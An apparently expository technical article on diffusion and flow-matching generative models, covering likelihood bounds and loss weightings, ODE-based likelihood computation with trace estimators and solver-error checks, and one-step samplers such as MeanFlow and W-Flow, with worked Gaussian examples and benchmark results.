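In the Gaussian example, the best denoiser has an average squared error of 4/(1 + 4·SNR), and integrating half of that over the SNR gives ½ log(1 + 4·SNR). If the SNR runs from 10,000 down to 0.0001, the average losses in nats are 0.0002 for the prior, −3.186 for the reconstruction and 5.298 for the diffusion steps. The reconstruction loss can be negative because the data are continuous and a density can exceed 1. The total, 2.112, equals the average negative log-likelihood of the data under their true density, which confirms the arithmetic.

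### Which noise levels count, and how much

The integral looks different when one measures the error in the noise estimate. Since x̂ = (z − σε̂)/α, the squared error in x is the squared error in ε divided by the SNR. Dividing dSNR by SNR gives dλ, where λ is the log-SNR, so

diffusion loss = ½ ∫ average ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

The likelihood bound therefore weights the noise error equally at every log-SNR λ. In *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, Kingma and Gao (2023) write the common training losses as the same integral with an extra factor w(λ), which equals 1 for the bound.

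Estimating this integral with uniformly drawn t requires multiplying each squared error by −dλ/dt, the rate at which the log-SNR falls as t increases. DDPM's simplified loss replaces this factor with 1. With DDPM's schedule, the factor in the bound is about 0.074 at step 10, where the image is almost clean, and 0.0055 at step 500, so the simplified loss reduces the weight of step 10 relative to step 500 by a factor of 13. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues got a bound of 3.70 BPD by training with the full weights and 3.75 with the simplified loss, which they preferred because it produced better images.

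Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, derive the same weighting in a different way. They describe the forward process as a stochastic differential equation in which g(t) is the strength of the noise added at time t. If the squared error in the score is weighted by g(t)², the loss plus a small prior term is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the data to the model. Because g² equals σ² times −dλ/dt, this is the w = 1 loss in different variables.

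The weighting alone is not enough in practice, because the factor varies so much over time that the loss becomes very noisy. Song and colleagues sample the heavily weighted times more often and correct for it, which cut the variance of the loss on CIFAR-10 from 98.48 to 0.068. One of their architectures reached 3.16 BPD with the original weights, 3.06 with the new weights, and 2.95 with both the new weights and the new sampling. On 32×32 ImageNet, the new weights alone gave a slightly worse result (3.91 against 3.90), and both changes together gave 3.86.

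Most image models still train with other weights. The factors below come from Kingma and Gao, who ignore constant multiples.

| Training loss | Weight w(λ) | Ever falls as noise increases? |
|---|---|---|
| Variational bound | 1 | no |
| Noise prediction with the "cosine" schedule | 1/cosh(λ/2) | yes, once λ is below 0 |
| Prediction of a mix of data and noise ("v"), cosine schedule | exp(−λ/2) | no |
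| Flow matching with straight paths | exp(−λ/2) | no |

The last column matters because of a theorem in the same paper. If the weight never falls as the noise increases, the weighted loss is still, apart from a constant, a variational bound for data with Gaussian noise added. One can build such a weight by adding up step functions, each of which counts all levels noisier than some time t and no others. The loss over those levels is the bound for z_t, treated as if it were the data, so the full loss is an average of bounds for data with different amounts of noise. A weight that falls again at the noisy end would need a negative sign on some of these bounds, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

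The share that goes to nearly clean data can be tiny. It is about one part in 10,000 with the weight exp(−λ/2) over the log-SNR range from 13.3 down to −5 that Kingma and colleagues learned for CIFAR-10. Such a model has mostly learned the densities of noised pictures, much like a TarFlow trained with Gaussian noise. Unlike TarFlow, the network takes the noise level as an input and covers the whole range, so one can still compute the w = 1 bound for clean pictures after training. The bound is valid whatever the training weight was, but a network that trained little on the cleanest levels will usually score worse on it.

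### Variational Diffusion Models

The integral over λ depends on the noise schedule only through its largest and smallest SNR. The path between these endpoints still affects how noisy a one-draw estimate is, because it determines how often each noise level is drawn. The model of Kingma and colleagues, usually called VDM, therefore learns the endpoints by improving the bound and the path by reducing the variance of the estimate.

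VDM's other important change concerns very small noise levels, where the density of z has sharp peaks at the 256 possible pixel values. An ordinary denoiser models these peaks poorly, so VDM also feeds the network the sine and cosine of each pixel value at high frequencies, which amplify tiny differences. With these inputs and a learned SNR range, the bound reached 2.65 BPD on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, 3.72 on 32×32 ImageNet and 3.40 on 64×64 ImageNet. These were records in 2021. The best earlier CIFAR-10 result without augmentation was 2.80, from an autoregressive Transformer. TarFlow has since reached a much lower BPD on 64×64 ImageNet.

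A bound is enough for lossless compression. Bits-back coding can store a picture, on average, in about as many bits as the negative bound, because it recovers the bits used for the random noisy versions. In the experiments of Kingma and colleagues, it took 2.76 bits per dimension with 250 steps, against a bound of 2.74. With 1,000 steps the bound improved to 2.67, but the code took 2.72 because rounding errors added up over the steps. Each step also requires a network call for every picture.

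### What the training avoids

Diffusion training scales well because each step is plain regression. The network can have any architecture whose output has the same shape as its input, since computing the loss doesn't require the network's inverse or Jacobian determinant. Training also doesn't require running the sampler. Maximum-likelihood training of a continuous flow, which moves points along a learned velocity field, requires solving a differential equation at every step. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Song and colleagues, a single solution of the corresponding equation took about 550 network evaluations, whereas diffusion training uses one evaluation per example, at one random noise level.

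### What it gives up: a noisy estimate

A diffusion model's bound for a particular input is an average over noise levels and noise draws, so an estimate from any finite number of draws is random. A coupling flow or TarFlow computes the input's likelihood in one pass and gives the same answer every time.

Kingma and colleagues found that the variance of this estimate for individual CIFAR-10 images was 0.53 with their learned schedule and 31.6 with DDPM's schedule, rescaled to the same endpoints. If these figures refer to one draw per image, the learned schedule gives a standard deviation of 0.73 BPD, or about 1,550 nats. Reducing the standard error for one image to 0.01 BPD would then take about 5,300 independent draws, each requiring a forward pass through the network, compared with about 316,000 for DDPM's schedule. Spreading the draws evenly over the noise levels reduces the number needed.

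With one draw for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the random error in the test-set average is only about 0.007 BPD. A model can therefore have a precise benchmark score even if its estimates for single images are too noisy to use as an alarm.

### What it gives up: a value in place of a bound

More draws remove the randomness but not the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) gives an exact formula for this gap at a single point. The gap is half the integral over time of g² times the average squared difference between the network's score and the true score of the noisy points that the model's own sampler passes through. The average is over noisy versions of the input. Nobody can compute the gap directly, because the sampler's true score is unknown.

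According to this formula, a gap appears when the network's scores at different noise levels are inconsistent with each other, so a wrong model does not necessarily have one. The table illustrates this for the Gaussian data with variance 4. It compares three denoisers, with infinitely many steps and an SNR running from infinity to zero. The values are average negative log-likelihoods in nats.

| Denoiser | Bound | Exact value | Gap |
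|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the true variance of 4 | 2.112 | 2.112 | 0 |
| Ideal for a variance of 1 | 2.919 | 2.919 | 0 |
| Outputs x̂ = 0 when the SNR is below 1, otherwise ideal for variance 4 | 3.307 | 2.490 | 0.817 |

The denoiser for variance 1 fits the data badly, but its scores belong to one consistent diffusion process, so the bound is exact. In the last row, the two halves of the denoiser do not match, and the sampler produces data with a variance of 1.44. This fits better than a variance of 1, but the bound is worse, so ranking the two models by their bounds would put them in the wrong order.

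The gap in the last row also varies with x, from 0.11 nats at x = 0 to 0.82 at x = 2 and 2.95 at x = 4. The bound still ranks the points correctly in this example because the log-likelihood also falls steadily as x moves away from zero. With thousands of coordinates, the bound is not guaranteed to rank points correctly.

The usual way to check the bound on real image models is to compare it with the likelihood from the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic equation of motion built from the same network. Across several models, Song and colleagues found the bound worse by 0.09 to 0.13 BPD on CIFAR-10 (roughly 190 to 280 nats per image) and by 0.05 to 0.10 BPD on 32×32 ImageNet. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a retrained VDM scored 2.66 BPD by the bound and 2.64 by the ODE on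 CIFAR-10, and 3.72 by both on 32×32 ImageNet.

These differences only approximate the gap. The bound applies to the random sampler and the ODE likelihood to a deterministic one, and the two samplers have the same distribution only when the learned score is consistent. The VDM bound also includes the reconstruction loss for whole-number pixels, while the ODE figure uses truncated-normal noise added to the pixels.

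Karczewski and colleagues give a computable limit on the average gap, but it covers only samples that the model itself generates, not the unfamiliar inputs an alarm has to detect. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a VDM on a classifier's internal features to build such an alarm. They computed the likelihood score by integrating the probability-flow ODE instead of using the bound.

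## Flow matching, and computing a likelihood by integration

The probability-flow ODE, used above to check the diffusion bound, gives a value instead of a bound. The method for computing that value comes from continuous normalizing flows. In such a flow a network v assigns a velocity to every point x at every time t, and the point follows

dx/dt = v(x, t)

from t = 0, where the points are Gaussian noise, to t = 1, where they form the data. (Time runs the other way in the diffusion models above, which start from clean data.) This is an ordinary differential equation, or ODE. If v is reasonably smooth, exactly one path passes through each point at each time, so running the equation backwards undoes it. The network itself does not have to be invertible.

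In *FFJORD*, Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained such flows by maximum likelihood with unrestricted networks. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 3.40 BPD, close to Glow's 3.35, with less than 2% of Glow's parameters. Training was slow because the numerical solver had to run twice at every step, the second time to compute the gradient. The image models took about five days to train on six GPUs. The number of network calls per solve also grew during training, sometimes prohibitively.

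### Regression on straight lines

Flow matching removes the solver from training. In the version that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, recommend, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a training example x₁ and draw Gaussian noise x₀ with the same number of coordinates.
2. Draw a time t uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁.
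4. Run the network once on x_t and t.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

The target x₁ − x₀ is the velocity of a point that travels from the noise to the data in a straight line in one unit of time. (Lipman and colleagues let the line end in a very narrow Gaussian around x₁, which changes the target slightly.)

Lines from many different pairs pass through the same x at the same t, and the network cannot know which pair it is looking at. As with noise prediction, the squared error is smallest when the output is the average of the possible targets:

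u(x, t) = E[x₁ − x₀ | x_t = x].

Nobody can compute u for photographs, so flow matching uses the same workaround as denoising score matching and regresses on single pairs. Lipman and colleagues prove that this gives the same gradient as regressing on u. Expanding the square shows why. The term ‖v‖² is the same in both losses. The cross term is linear in the target, so averaging over pairs turns x₁ − x₀ into u. The losses differ only in the squared length of the target, which does not depend on the network.

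Points moving at the average velocity have the right distribution at every time. The rate at which probability enters or leaves a small region depends on density times velocity at the region's boundary. At each place, this product is the sum over all pairs of the pair's density times its velocity, which equals the total density times the average velocity. Probability therefore enters and leaves every region at the same rate whether points move at the local average velocity or each follow their own line. *Improving and generalizing flow-based generative models with minibatch optimal transport* (2023) proves this for any conditioning variable, including pairs of noise and data.

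A Gaussian example makes the average concrete. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Then x_t has variance

V(t) = (1 − t)² + 0.01t²,

and the average velocity is the covariance of x₁ − x₀ with x_t, divided by V and multiplied by x:

u(x, t) = x · (0.01t − (1 − t)) / V(t).

At t = 0.5 and x = 1 this is −1.96. Two of the pairs that pass through this point are x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 0, with velocity −2, and x₀ = 1.9 and x₁ = 0.1, with velocity −1.8.

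The paths of the averaged field are curved even though each pair's line is straight. In the example, a point that starts at 1 and ends at 0.1 is at 0.5025 halfway through, where a straight path would put it at 0.55. One solver step is enough for a single straight line, but *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026), a software library for inferring the parameters of scientific simulators, gives 10 to 50 steps as typical for the averaged field.

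### How it relates to diffusion

The point x_t has the form αx + σε from the diffusion section, with α = t and σ = 1 − t. Flow matching therefore trains on data with Gaussian noise added, as diffusion does. It differs from diffusion in what the network outputs and in how much weight each noise level gets in training.

The outputs are interchangeable. If ε̂ is the noise estimate at x_t, the velocity is

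v = (x_t − ε̂)/t,

so a network trained for one can serve as the other. The conversion also gives the weighting. An error in ε̂ becomes an error 1/t times as large in v, so the squared error grows by a factor of 1/t². The log-SNR is λ = 2 log(t/(1 − t)), and a step dt corresponds to t(1 − t)/2 times dλ. Together the factors are (1 − t)/(2t), or ½exp(−λ/2), which is the flow-matching weight in the table of training losses above.

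Diffusion models have a velocity field of their own. Their forward process consists of a deterministic drift f, which usually shrinks the data, and random noise of strength g. The probability-flow ODE replaces the noise with a second drift:

dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x).

The noise spreads probability from denser regions to sparser ones. Moving every point down the slope of the log-density at speed ½g²|∇ log p_t| changes the density in the same way, so the random and deterministic processes have the same distribution at every time. The trained network supplies the score ∇ log p_t. Lipman and colleagues show that flow matching with a diffusion model's α and σ has the velocity field of this deterministic process as its target.

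They also trained the same network design with five losses, which separates the effect of the path from the effect of the loss. The NFE figures are averages for sampling with an adaptive solver.

| Training | CIFAR-10 BPD | FID | NFE | ImageNet 64×64 BPD | FID | NFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction (DDPM) | 3.12 | 7.48 | 274 | 3.32 | 17.36 | 264 |
| Score matching | 3.16 | 19.94 | 242 | 3.40 | 19.74 | 441 |
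| Score matching with likelihood weights | 3.09 | 20.78 | 428 | 3.36 | 24.95 | 601 |
| Flow matching, diffusion path | 3.10 | 8.06 | 183 | 3.33 | 16.88 | 187 |
| Flow matching, straight path | 2.99 | 6.35 | 142 | 3.31 | 14.45 | 138 |

Flow matching on the diffusion path scored about the same as DDPM and needed about 30% fewer network calls. The straight path further lowered both the FID and the number of network calls on both datasets. Its likelihood was clearly better only on CIFAR-10, and at 64×64 it beat DDPM by 0.01 BPD. All five losses gave high FIDs on CIFAR-10, and Lipman and colleagues suspect this is because they did not tune the network for that dataset.

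### Scoring a point

Suppose the flow moves a point for a very short time h. The new position is x + h·v(x, t), and the Jacobian of this small step is the identity matrix plus h·J, where J holds the derivatives of v with respect to x. To first order in h, the logarithm of its determinant is h times the trace of J, the sum of the diagonal entries. All the other terms of the determinant contain h² or higher powers. The trace of J is the divergence of the velocity field. By the change-of-variables rule, the log-density at the moving point therefore changes at the rate

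d log p_t(x(t))/dt = −div v(x(t), t).

This is the instantaneous change-of-variables formula. A discrete flow needs a full determinant, and hence a triangular design, but here a sum of diagonal entries is enough for any network. Adding up the changes along the path gives

log p₁(x) = log p₀(x(0)) − ∫₀¹ div v(x(t), t) dt,

where p₀ is the standard Gaussian density and x(0) is the noise from which the flow would produce x. To score a point:

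1. Start at the point itself, at t = 1, with a running total of zero.
2. Step backwards in time along v and add the divergence times the step length to the total.
3. At t = 0, compute the Gaussian log-density of the position reached and subtract the total.

In the Gaussian example, the point x = 0.1 goes back to x(0) = 1, which has a log-density of −1.419. The integral of the divergence is log 0.1 = −2.303. Subtracting it gives −1.419 + 2.303 = 0.884, the log-density at 0.1 of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1.

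The same procedure computes a diffusion model's likelihood, with the probability-flow ODE supplying the velocity field. Diffusion time starts at the data, so the solver runs forwards and the integral has a plus sign. Both ends of the integral introduce small errors. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) starts at time 0.00001 instead of zero. The calculation also treats the noisiest version as pure noise, although the diffusion schedule in the comparison above leaves 0.7% of the data's amplitude in it. A straight path avoids this second error because it reaches pure noise exactly.

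Most of the computation goes into the divergence, because each diagonal entry of J needs its own derivative pass. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 passes per step, or about 3.1 million over 1,024 steps. Grathwohl and colleagues could not compute the divergence exactly for their models of CIFAR-10 or even of MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of digits. Amerio therefore recommends normalizing flows, which compute the density in a single pass, when a program has to evaluate it repeatedly, as a Markov chain sampler does at every step.

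### Estimating the divergence with random probes

Hutchinson's estimator replaces the 3,072 passes with one. It uses a probe, a vector r of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, to compute rᵀJr, which is the sum of J_ij·r_i·r_j over all i and j. The products r_i·r_j average to 0 when i and j differ, and r_i² averages to 1, so the average of rᵀJr over probes is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. One backward pass gives rᵀJ, with about as much computation as running the network, and multiplying by r adds very little. Scoring one picture in 1,024 steps then takes 1,024 forward and 1,024 backward passes.

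The estimate has the right average but is random. Its variance depends on S, the symmetric part of J, with entries S_ij = (J_ij + J_ji)/2:

- If the entries of r are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance is 2 times the sum of S_ij² over the off-diagonal entries.
- If the entries of r are Gaussian, the variance is 2 times the sum of S_ij² over all entries.

For example, the matrix J with rows (−1, 0.5) and (0.3, −2) has trace −3. A ±1 probe gives an estimate of −2.2 or −3.8 with equal probability, so the estimate has a variance of 0.64. With a Gaussian probe, the variance is 10.64.

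An adaptive solver, which chooses its own step lengths, needs the same velocity and divergence whenever it returns to the same point and time. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore keep one probe for the whole solve. The estimate is still correct on average, but the errors at different steps no longer cancel as they would with a new probe at each step. If a picture consisted of 3,072 independent coordinates like the one in the Gaussian example, J would be a multiple of the identity matrix and a ±1 probe would give the exact answer. One Gaussian probe for the whole solve would give a standard deviation of about 180 nats, or 0.085 BPD. A new Gaussian probe at each of 1,024 equal steps, which a fixed-step solver allows, would reduce it to about 6 nats. Pixels in real pictures depend on one another, so the Jacobian has sizeable off-diagonal entries and ±1 probes are noisy too.

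Averaging n independent probes divides the variance by n. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses fewer than 10 per trace. Grathwohl and colleagues also reduce the variance when the network has a narrow hidden layer. The trace of a product of two matrices does not depend on their order, so the probe can have the width of the hidden layer instead of the input. This sped up training with Gaussian probes but not with ±1 probes.

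Grathwohl and colleagues found that the estimator added a variance of less than 0.0001 to the log-likelihood over whole image validation sets. The noise in a single image's log-likelihood can be far larger.

The estimate is also unbiased only for the logarithm of the density. *Neural Networks with Cheap Differential Operators* (2019), which designs networks whose exact trace takes little computation, warns that an unbiased log-density has limited uses. Exponentiating it to get a density magnifies upward errors more than downward ones, so the estimated density is too high on average, and averaging several estimates does not correct this.

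### Solver error in one dimension

The Gaussian example also shows what happens with too few steps. Its divergence,

(0.01t − (1 − t)) / ((1 − t)² + 0.01t²),

is half the derivative of log V(t). The true integral from 0 to 1 is therefore ½ log(0.01/1) = log 0.1 = −2.303. The simplest solver, Euler's method, divides the time into equal steps and uses the velocity and divergence at the start of each step for the whole step. The table shows what it gives for the point x = 0.1 when it starts at t = 1 and runs backwards.

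| Steps | Integral of the divergence | Noise position reached | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 2 | −0.48 | 0.099 | −0.44 |
| 4 | −1.46 | 0.281 | 0.50 |
| 8 | −2.01 | 0.538 | 0.95 |
| 16 | −2.21 | 0.750 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | −2.302 | 0.996 | 0.887 |
| Exact | −2.303 | 1 | 0.884 |

With one step, even the sign of the integral is wrong. The velocity at t = 1 equals x, so a single backward step sends every point to 0. Every point on the line then gets the same density, 0.147, which makes the total probability infinite. A coarse solve can give a BPD below zero because its result is not the density of any distribution.

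The trouble is near the data end, where the divergence changes fastest. It starts at −1 at t = 0, falls to about −5 near t = 0.89, and rises to +1 at t = 1. The minimum occurs when the remaining noise, 1 − t, is about equal to the standard deviation s of the data. When s is small, the minimum is about −1/(2s), so for s = 0.01 the divergence falls to about −50 near t = 0.99.

Images have many such narrow directions. A pixel that its neighbours predict almost perfectly varies little beyond its dequantization noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0023 on the scale from −1 to 1. The derivative of a perfectly trained field along such a coordinate would dip to about −220 within the last half per cent of the time interval. Equal steps have to be very short to resolve this dip. Adaptive solvers shorten their steps only where the error is large, but they still need many network calls if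 the field changes abruptly.

The error can have either sign. The one-step solve in the table evaluates the divergence at exactly t = 1, where it is +1, and so gives too low a density. If the first evaluation falls in the dip, the density is far too high. This happens with the flow-matching model of Ai and colleagues, whose score fell from 3.12 BPD to an invalid −9.93 with 8 steps. With 4, 2 and 1 Euler steps, the score is −24.01, −52.85 and −111.19. Its distance from 3.12 roughly doubles each time the step length doubles (13, 27, 56 and 114). This is consistent with an error that comes from a single evaluation near the data, where the divergence is about −79 per coordinate, multiplied by the length of the first step. The network may not reproduce the final climb to +1 because very few training times fall there.

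### In what sense the result is exact

Papers often call likelihoods from the ODE exact because the formula gives the density of the distribution that the learned ODE produces, without the gap of a variational bound. Solver error and trace error remain, but more computation can make both arbitrarily small.

The result does not establish how close the learned distribution is to the data. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that, when the learned score is imperfect, the score-matching loss has no guaranteed relation to the KL divergence between the data and the ODE's distribution. Amerio makes the same point about the flow-matching loss, although a bound holds if both the true and the learned fields are smooth enough. Training penalizes errors in the velocity, but the density depends on the velocity's derivatives.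 A ripple in the field with an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.01 adds at most 0.000001 per coordinate to the squared error, but its slope reaches 0.63, so it can change the divergence by up to 0.63 per coordinate.

The density is also specific to the ODE sampler, and it matches the random sampler's distribution only if the learned score is consistent. Tracking a likelihood along a random sampling path takes a different formula. Taking a few large steps along the ODE also changes the distribution of the samples, as does using a flow map, a network that jumps across many steps at once, unless it has learned the jumps perfectly.

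### A checking routine

An error in the solver, the trace, the code or the pixel noise can produce a plausible but wrong likelihood, and four checks distinguish between these errors.

1. Refine the solver. Score the same few hundred inputs with N, 2N and 4N steps, or with successively tighter tolerances, and keep the probes and the pixel noise the same in every run. Compare the values input by input, since errors can cancel in the average. One refinement is not enough: in the table above, 8 and 16 steps give 0.95 and 1.01, which look nearly settled, but the true value is 0.884. Grathwohl and colleagues found that errors became noticeable during training at tolerances above 0.00001, while extremely tight tolerances ran into rounding errors. It also helps to solve forwards again from the noise position and see whether the original input comes back.

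2. Repeat the trace estimate. Keep the solver and the pixel noise fixed, change only the probes, and record the standard deviation for each input. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* averages its reported scores over five runs, which is adequate for a test-set mean. For an alarm, compare the standard deviation for each input with the usual spread between normal inputs.

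3. Test on a density with a known formula. Replace the network with the exact velocity field of a Gaussian that has as many coordinates as the real data. Errors in the sign, the direction of time or the scaling then show up at once. The coordinates should have different spreads, and a rotation should mix them, because ±1 probes have no error at all on a diagonal Jacobian and would pass the test without showing their noise. Next, train a small model on data with a known density, as Ai and colleagues do with a two-dimensional checkerboard. For a model with one or two coordinates, one can also add up the density over a fine grid. When Grathwohl and colleagues did so, the total approached 1 as they tightened the tolerance.

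4. State the dequantization. Lipman and colleagues add K different draws of uniform noise to each picture, average the K densities and take the logarithm. Their straight-path model scores 3.11 BPD on CIFAR-10 with K = 1, 3.01 with K = 20 and 2.99 with K = 50. With K = 1 it would lose to the likelihood-weighted model in the table of training losses, which scores 3.09 with K = 50. Averaging over more draws brings the result closer to the probability of the original whole-number pixels, but K = 50 takes fifty solves per picture. Probe noise also raises this kind of average. If it has a standard deviation of 10 nats and each draw has its own probe, the luckiest of 50 draws dominates and the result is roughly 19 nats too high, or 0.009 BPD. A published score should therefore come with the type of noise, K, the number of probes, the solver's tolerance and any cutoff in time.

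## One-step and few-step samplers

Sampling from a flow-matching model takes many steps because its paths curve, and a long solver step strays from the path. In *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that even the exact marginal velocity field produces curved paths, so network error is not the only cause.

A single Euler step from noise to data fails because it sends every noise point to the mean of the data. At t = 0, the position x carries no information about the data point it is paired with, so the average of x₁ − x₀ at x is the mean of the data minus x. In the Gaussian example, the data have a standard deviation of 0.1, but samples from one, two and four Euler steps have standard deviations of 0, 0.010 and 0.028. The CIFAR-10 flow-matching model of Ai and colleagues has an FID of 313.5 with one step, 20.6 with eight and 2.60 with 200.

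### The flow map and three ways to learn it

A flow map Φ(x, t, s) gives the position at time s of the path that passes through x at time t. One can write it as

Φ(x, t, s) = x + (s − t) · u(x, t, s),

where u is the average velocity between the two times, the integral of v along the path divided by s − t. When s approaches t, u becomes the ordinary velocity v. In the Gaussian example, Φ(x, t, s) = x · √(V(s)/V(t)). The average velocity from noise to data is −0.9x, while the velocity at the start is −x. One step with the average velocity takes the point 1 to 0.1, which is exactly right.

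A network u that satisfies u(x, t, t) = v(x, t) gives the correct flow map if it also meets any one of three conditions:

- Lagrangian: ∂Φ/∂s = v(Φ(x, t, s), s). If the end time moves, the endpoint moves with the velocity at the place it has reached.
- Eulerian: ∂Φ/∂t + (∂Φ/∂x) · v(x, t) = 0. If the starting point slides along its own path, the endpoint stays where it is.
- Semigroup: Φ(Φ(x, t, r), r, s) = Φ(x, t, s). Two jumps in a row end at the same place as one long jump.

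The requirement u(x, t, t) = v(x, t) is essential because it rules out a network that outputs zero everywhere. Such a network meets all three conditions with respect to its own velocity, but it never moves a sample.

| Method | Condition it trains on | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency models | Eulerian, with s fixed at the data end | the endpoints predicted from two nearby points on one path |
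| Shortcut models | semigroup, with r halfway between t and s | one jump and two jumps of half the length |
| MeanFlow | Eulerian, for any t ≤ s | u and a target built from the data velocity and the derivative of u |
| Lagrangian self-distillation | Lagrangian, for any t and s | the speed of the endpoint and the velocity at that place |

Consistency models jump only to the data end, so their network needs one time input instead of two. Geng and colleagues note that training these models can be unstable and needs a schedule that tightens the spacing of the time steps as training proceeds. A shortcut model trains u(x, t, s) to match the average of its own two half-jumps. Ai and colleagues trained a version with jump lengths of 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/128. They used three quarters of each batch for ordinary flow matching, which ties the shortest jumps to the data.

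All these methods have to learn long jumps without direct examples of them. Ordinary flow matching can train on random pairs of noise and data because the average of their velocities is the target velocity. Training a network to predict the endpoint from random pairs would instead give the mean of the data for every noise point. *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes the two usual ways around this. Shortcut models pass information from short jumps to longer ones, so the data influence the longest jumps only indirectly. MeanFlow includes the data velocity in the target for every jump, but this requires differentiating the network, which takes more computation and may make training less stable.

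### MeanFlow

MeanFlow starts from the definition of the average velocity, multiplied by s − t:

(s − t) · u(x_t, t, s) = ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, from t to s.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to the start time t, holding s fixed and letting x_t move along its path. The left side gives −u + (s − t) · du/dt by the product rule. The right side gives −v(x_t, t), because a later start removes the first piece of the integral. Rearranging gives the MeanFlow identity,

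u(x_t, t, s) = v(x_t, t) + (s − t) · du/dt.

(Geng and colleagues let time run from data to noise, so their version has a minus sign.) The identity has no integral and uses only quantities at the starting point. The derivative du/dt is taken along the path of the moving point, so it equals (∂u/∂x) · v + ∂u/∂t. In the Gaussian example with t = 0, s = 1 and x = 1, v is −1 and du/dt is 0.1, which gives −0.9 as before.

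One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a training example x₁, noise x₀ and two times t ≤ s.
2. Compute x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ and the pair's velocity w = x₁ − x₀.
3. Run one Jacobian-vector product, an operation that returns both the network's output u(x_t, t, s) and its rate of change when x moves at velocity w, t at speed 1 and s not at all.
4. Form the target w + (s − t) · du/dt and treat it as a constant (a stop-gradient).
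5. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between u and the target.

When t = s, this is ordinary flow matching. The stop-gradient avoids differentiating through a derivative, which keeps the extra computation below 20% of the training time. It also justifies using w in place of the unknown v because, as Ai and colleagues explain, the averaging argument for ordinary flow matching still holds when the target is constant.

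MeanFlow samples with one network call by drawing noise x₀ and returning x₀ + u(x₀, 0, 1), where u is the predicted average velocity between the two times. It can also take several steps by chaining shorter jumps. Classifier-free guidance normally doubles the number of calls, but MeanFlow mixes the class-conditional and unconditional velocities in its training target, so one-step sampling with guidance still takes one call.

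Geng and colleagues tested these choices with a small Transformer on ImageNet at 256×256, using 32×32×4 latent codes. When t always equalled s, the FID with one network call was 328.9. It fell to 61.1 when t and s differed in a quarter of the pairs, close to the 58.9 of a comparable flow model with 250 calls. Deliberately wrong versions of the derivative gave FIDs between 138 and 329. Adding guidance of the right strength lowered the FID from 61.1 to 15.5.

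The largest MeanFlow model, which has 676 million parameters and was trained from scratch for 240 epochs, reached an FID of 3.43 with one network call in May 2025. The best earlier one-call model of this kind, a shortcut model, reached 10.60. With two calls and longer training, MeanFlow reached 2.20, about level with standard diffusion Transformers that use 500 calls.

A one-call sampler can have a good FID without reproducing the distribution. In *RMFlow*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained MeanFlow on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where they could compare histograms with the true distribution. The KL divergence was 0.81 with one call, 0.41 with 8 and 0.10 with 32. On a benchmark of small molecules, one-call samples often consisted of disconnected pieces. Adding a likelihood term to the loss and a small amount of noise after the jump lowered the one-call divergence on the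 mixture to 0.23.

### Moving the iteration into training

Later in 2025, an improved MeanFlow brought the one-call FID to 1.72. The next large gains came from dropping the path between noise and data. A Drifting Model is a single network that maps noise to a sample. According to *CoDrift* (2026), training moves each generated sample x to x + V(x), then regresses the network on the new position. The field V attracts x to real data and repels it from other generated samples. The many small moves happen during training, so sampling still takes one call. Swapping the real and generated distributions reverses the sign of V, so V is zero when they match.

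Li and Zhu derive the same rule from the semigroup condition. They split the jump from noise to data into a long jump and a very short last step. Near the data, the ideal velocity has a closed formula, an average over data points weighted by their closeness to x. Only nearby points matter there, so a training batch is enough to estimate the velocity. As the last step shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the attraction term. A more accurate approximation of the step also produces the repulsion term.

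Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, object that the converse does not hold. V can vanish while the two distributions still differ, and training can then stall. Their W-Flow instead chooses a measure of distance between distributions, the Sinkhorn divergence, and moves the generated samples in the direction that reduces it fastest. The field is

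V(x) = T_data(x) − T_gen(x).

T_data(x) is the average of the real samples that a transport plan assigns to x. The plan matches the whole batch of generated samples to the whole batch of real ones while keeping the total distance low, so every real sample must receive its share of the weight. T_gen(x) is the same average taken over other generated samples instead of real ones. The field is zero only when the generated and real distributions match.

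In a face-generation test where 95% of the training faces were of older people and 5% were of children, a Drifting Model generated almost no children, while W-Flow still generated them. If T_gen is estimated by matching a batch against itself, a sample can pair with itself at zero distance. Matching against a second, independent batch lowered the FID from 17.6 to 7.1 in a small ImageNet experiment.

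W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29 in one call in May 2026, and two later models have gone lower. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach...* (Xu and Wang, 2026) trains one of them, FiST, in two phases. FiST first learns to imitate selected points on a diffusion-type teacher's paths, then trains all its steps together against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Imitation alone gave an FID of 5.23 with three steps, and the second phase lowered it to 1.11. The discriminator depends heavily on its pretrained features; with a weaker feature network, the FID stayed above 8.

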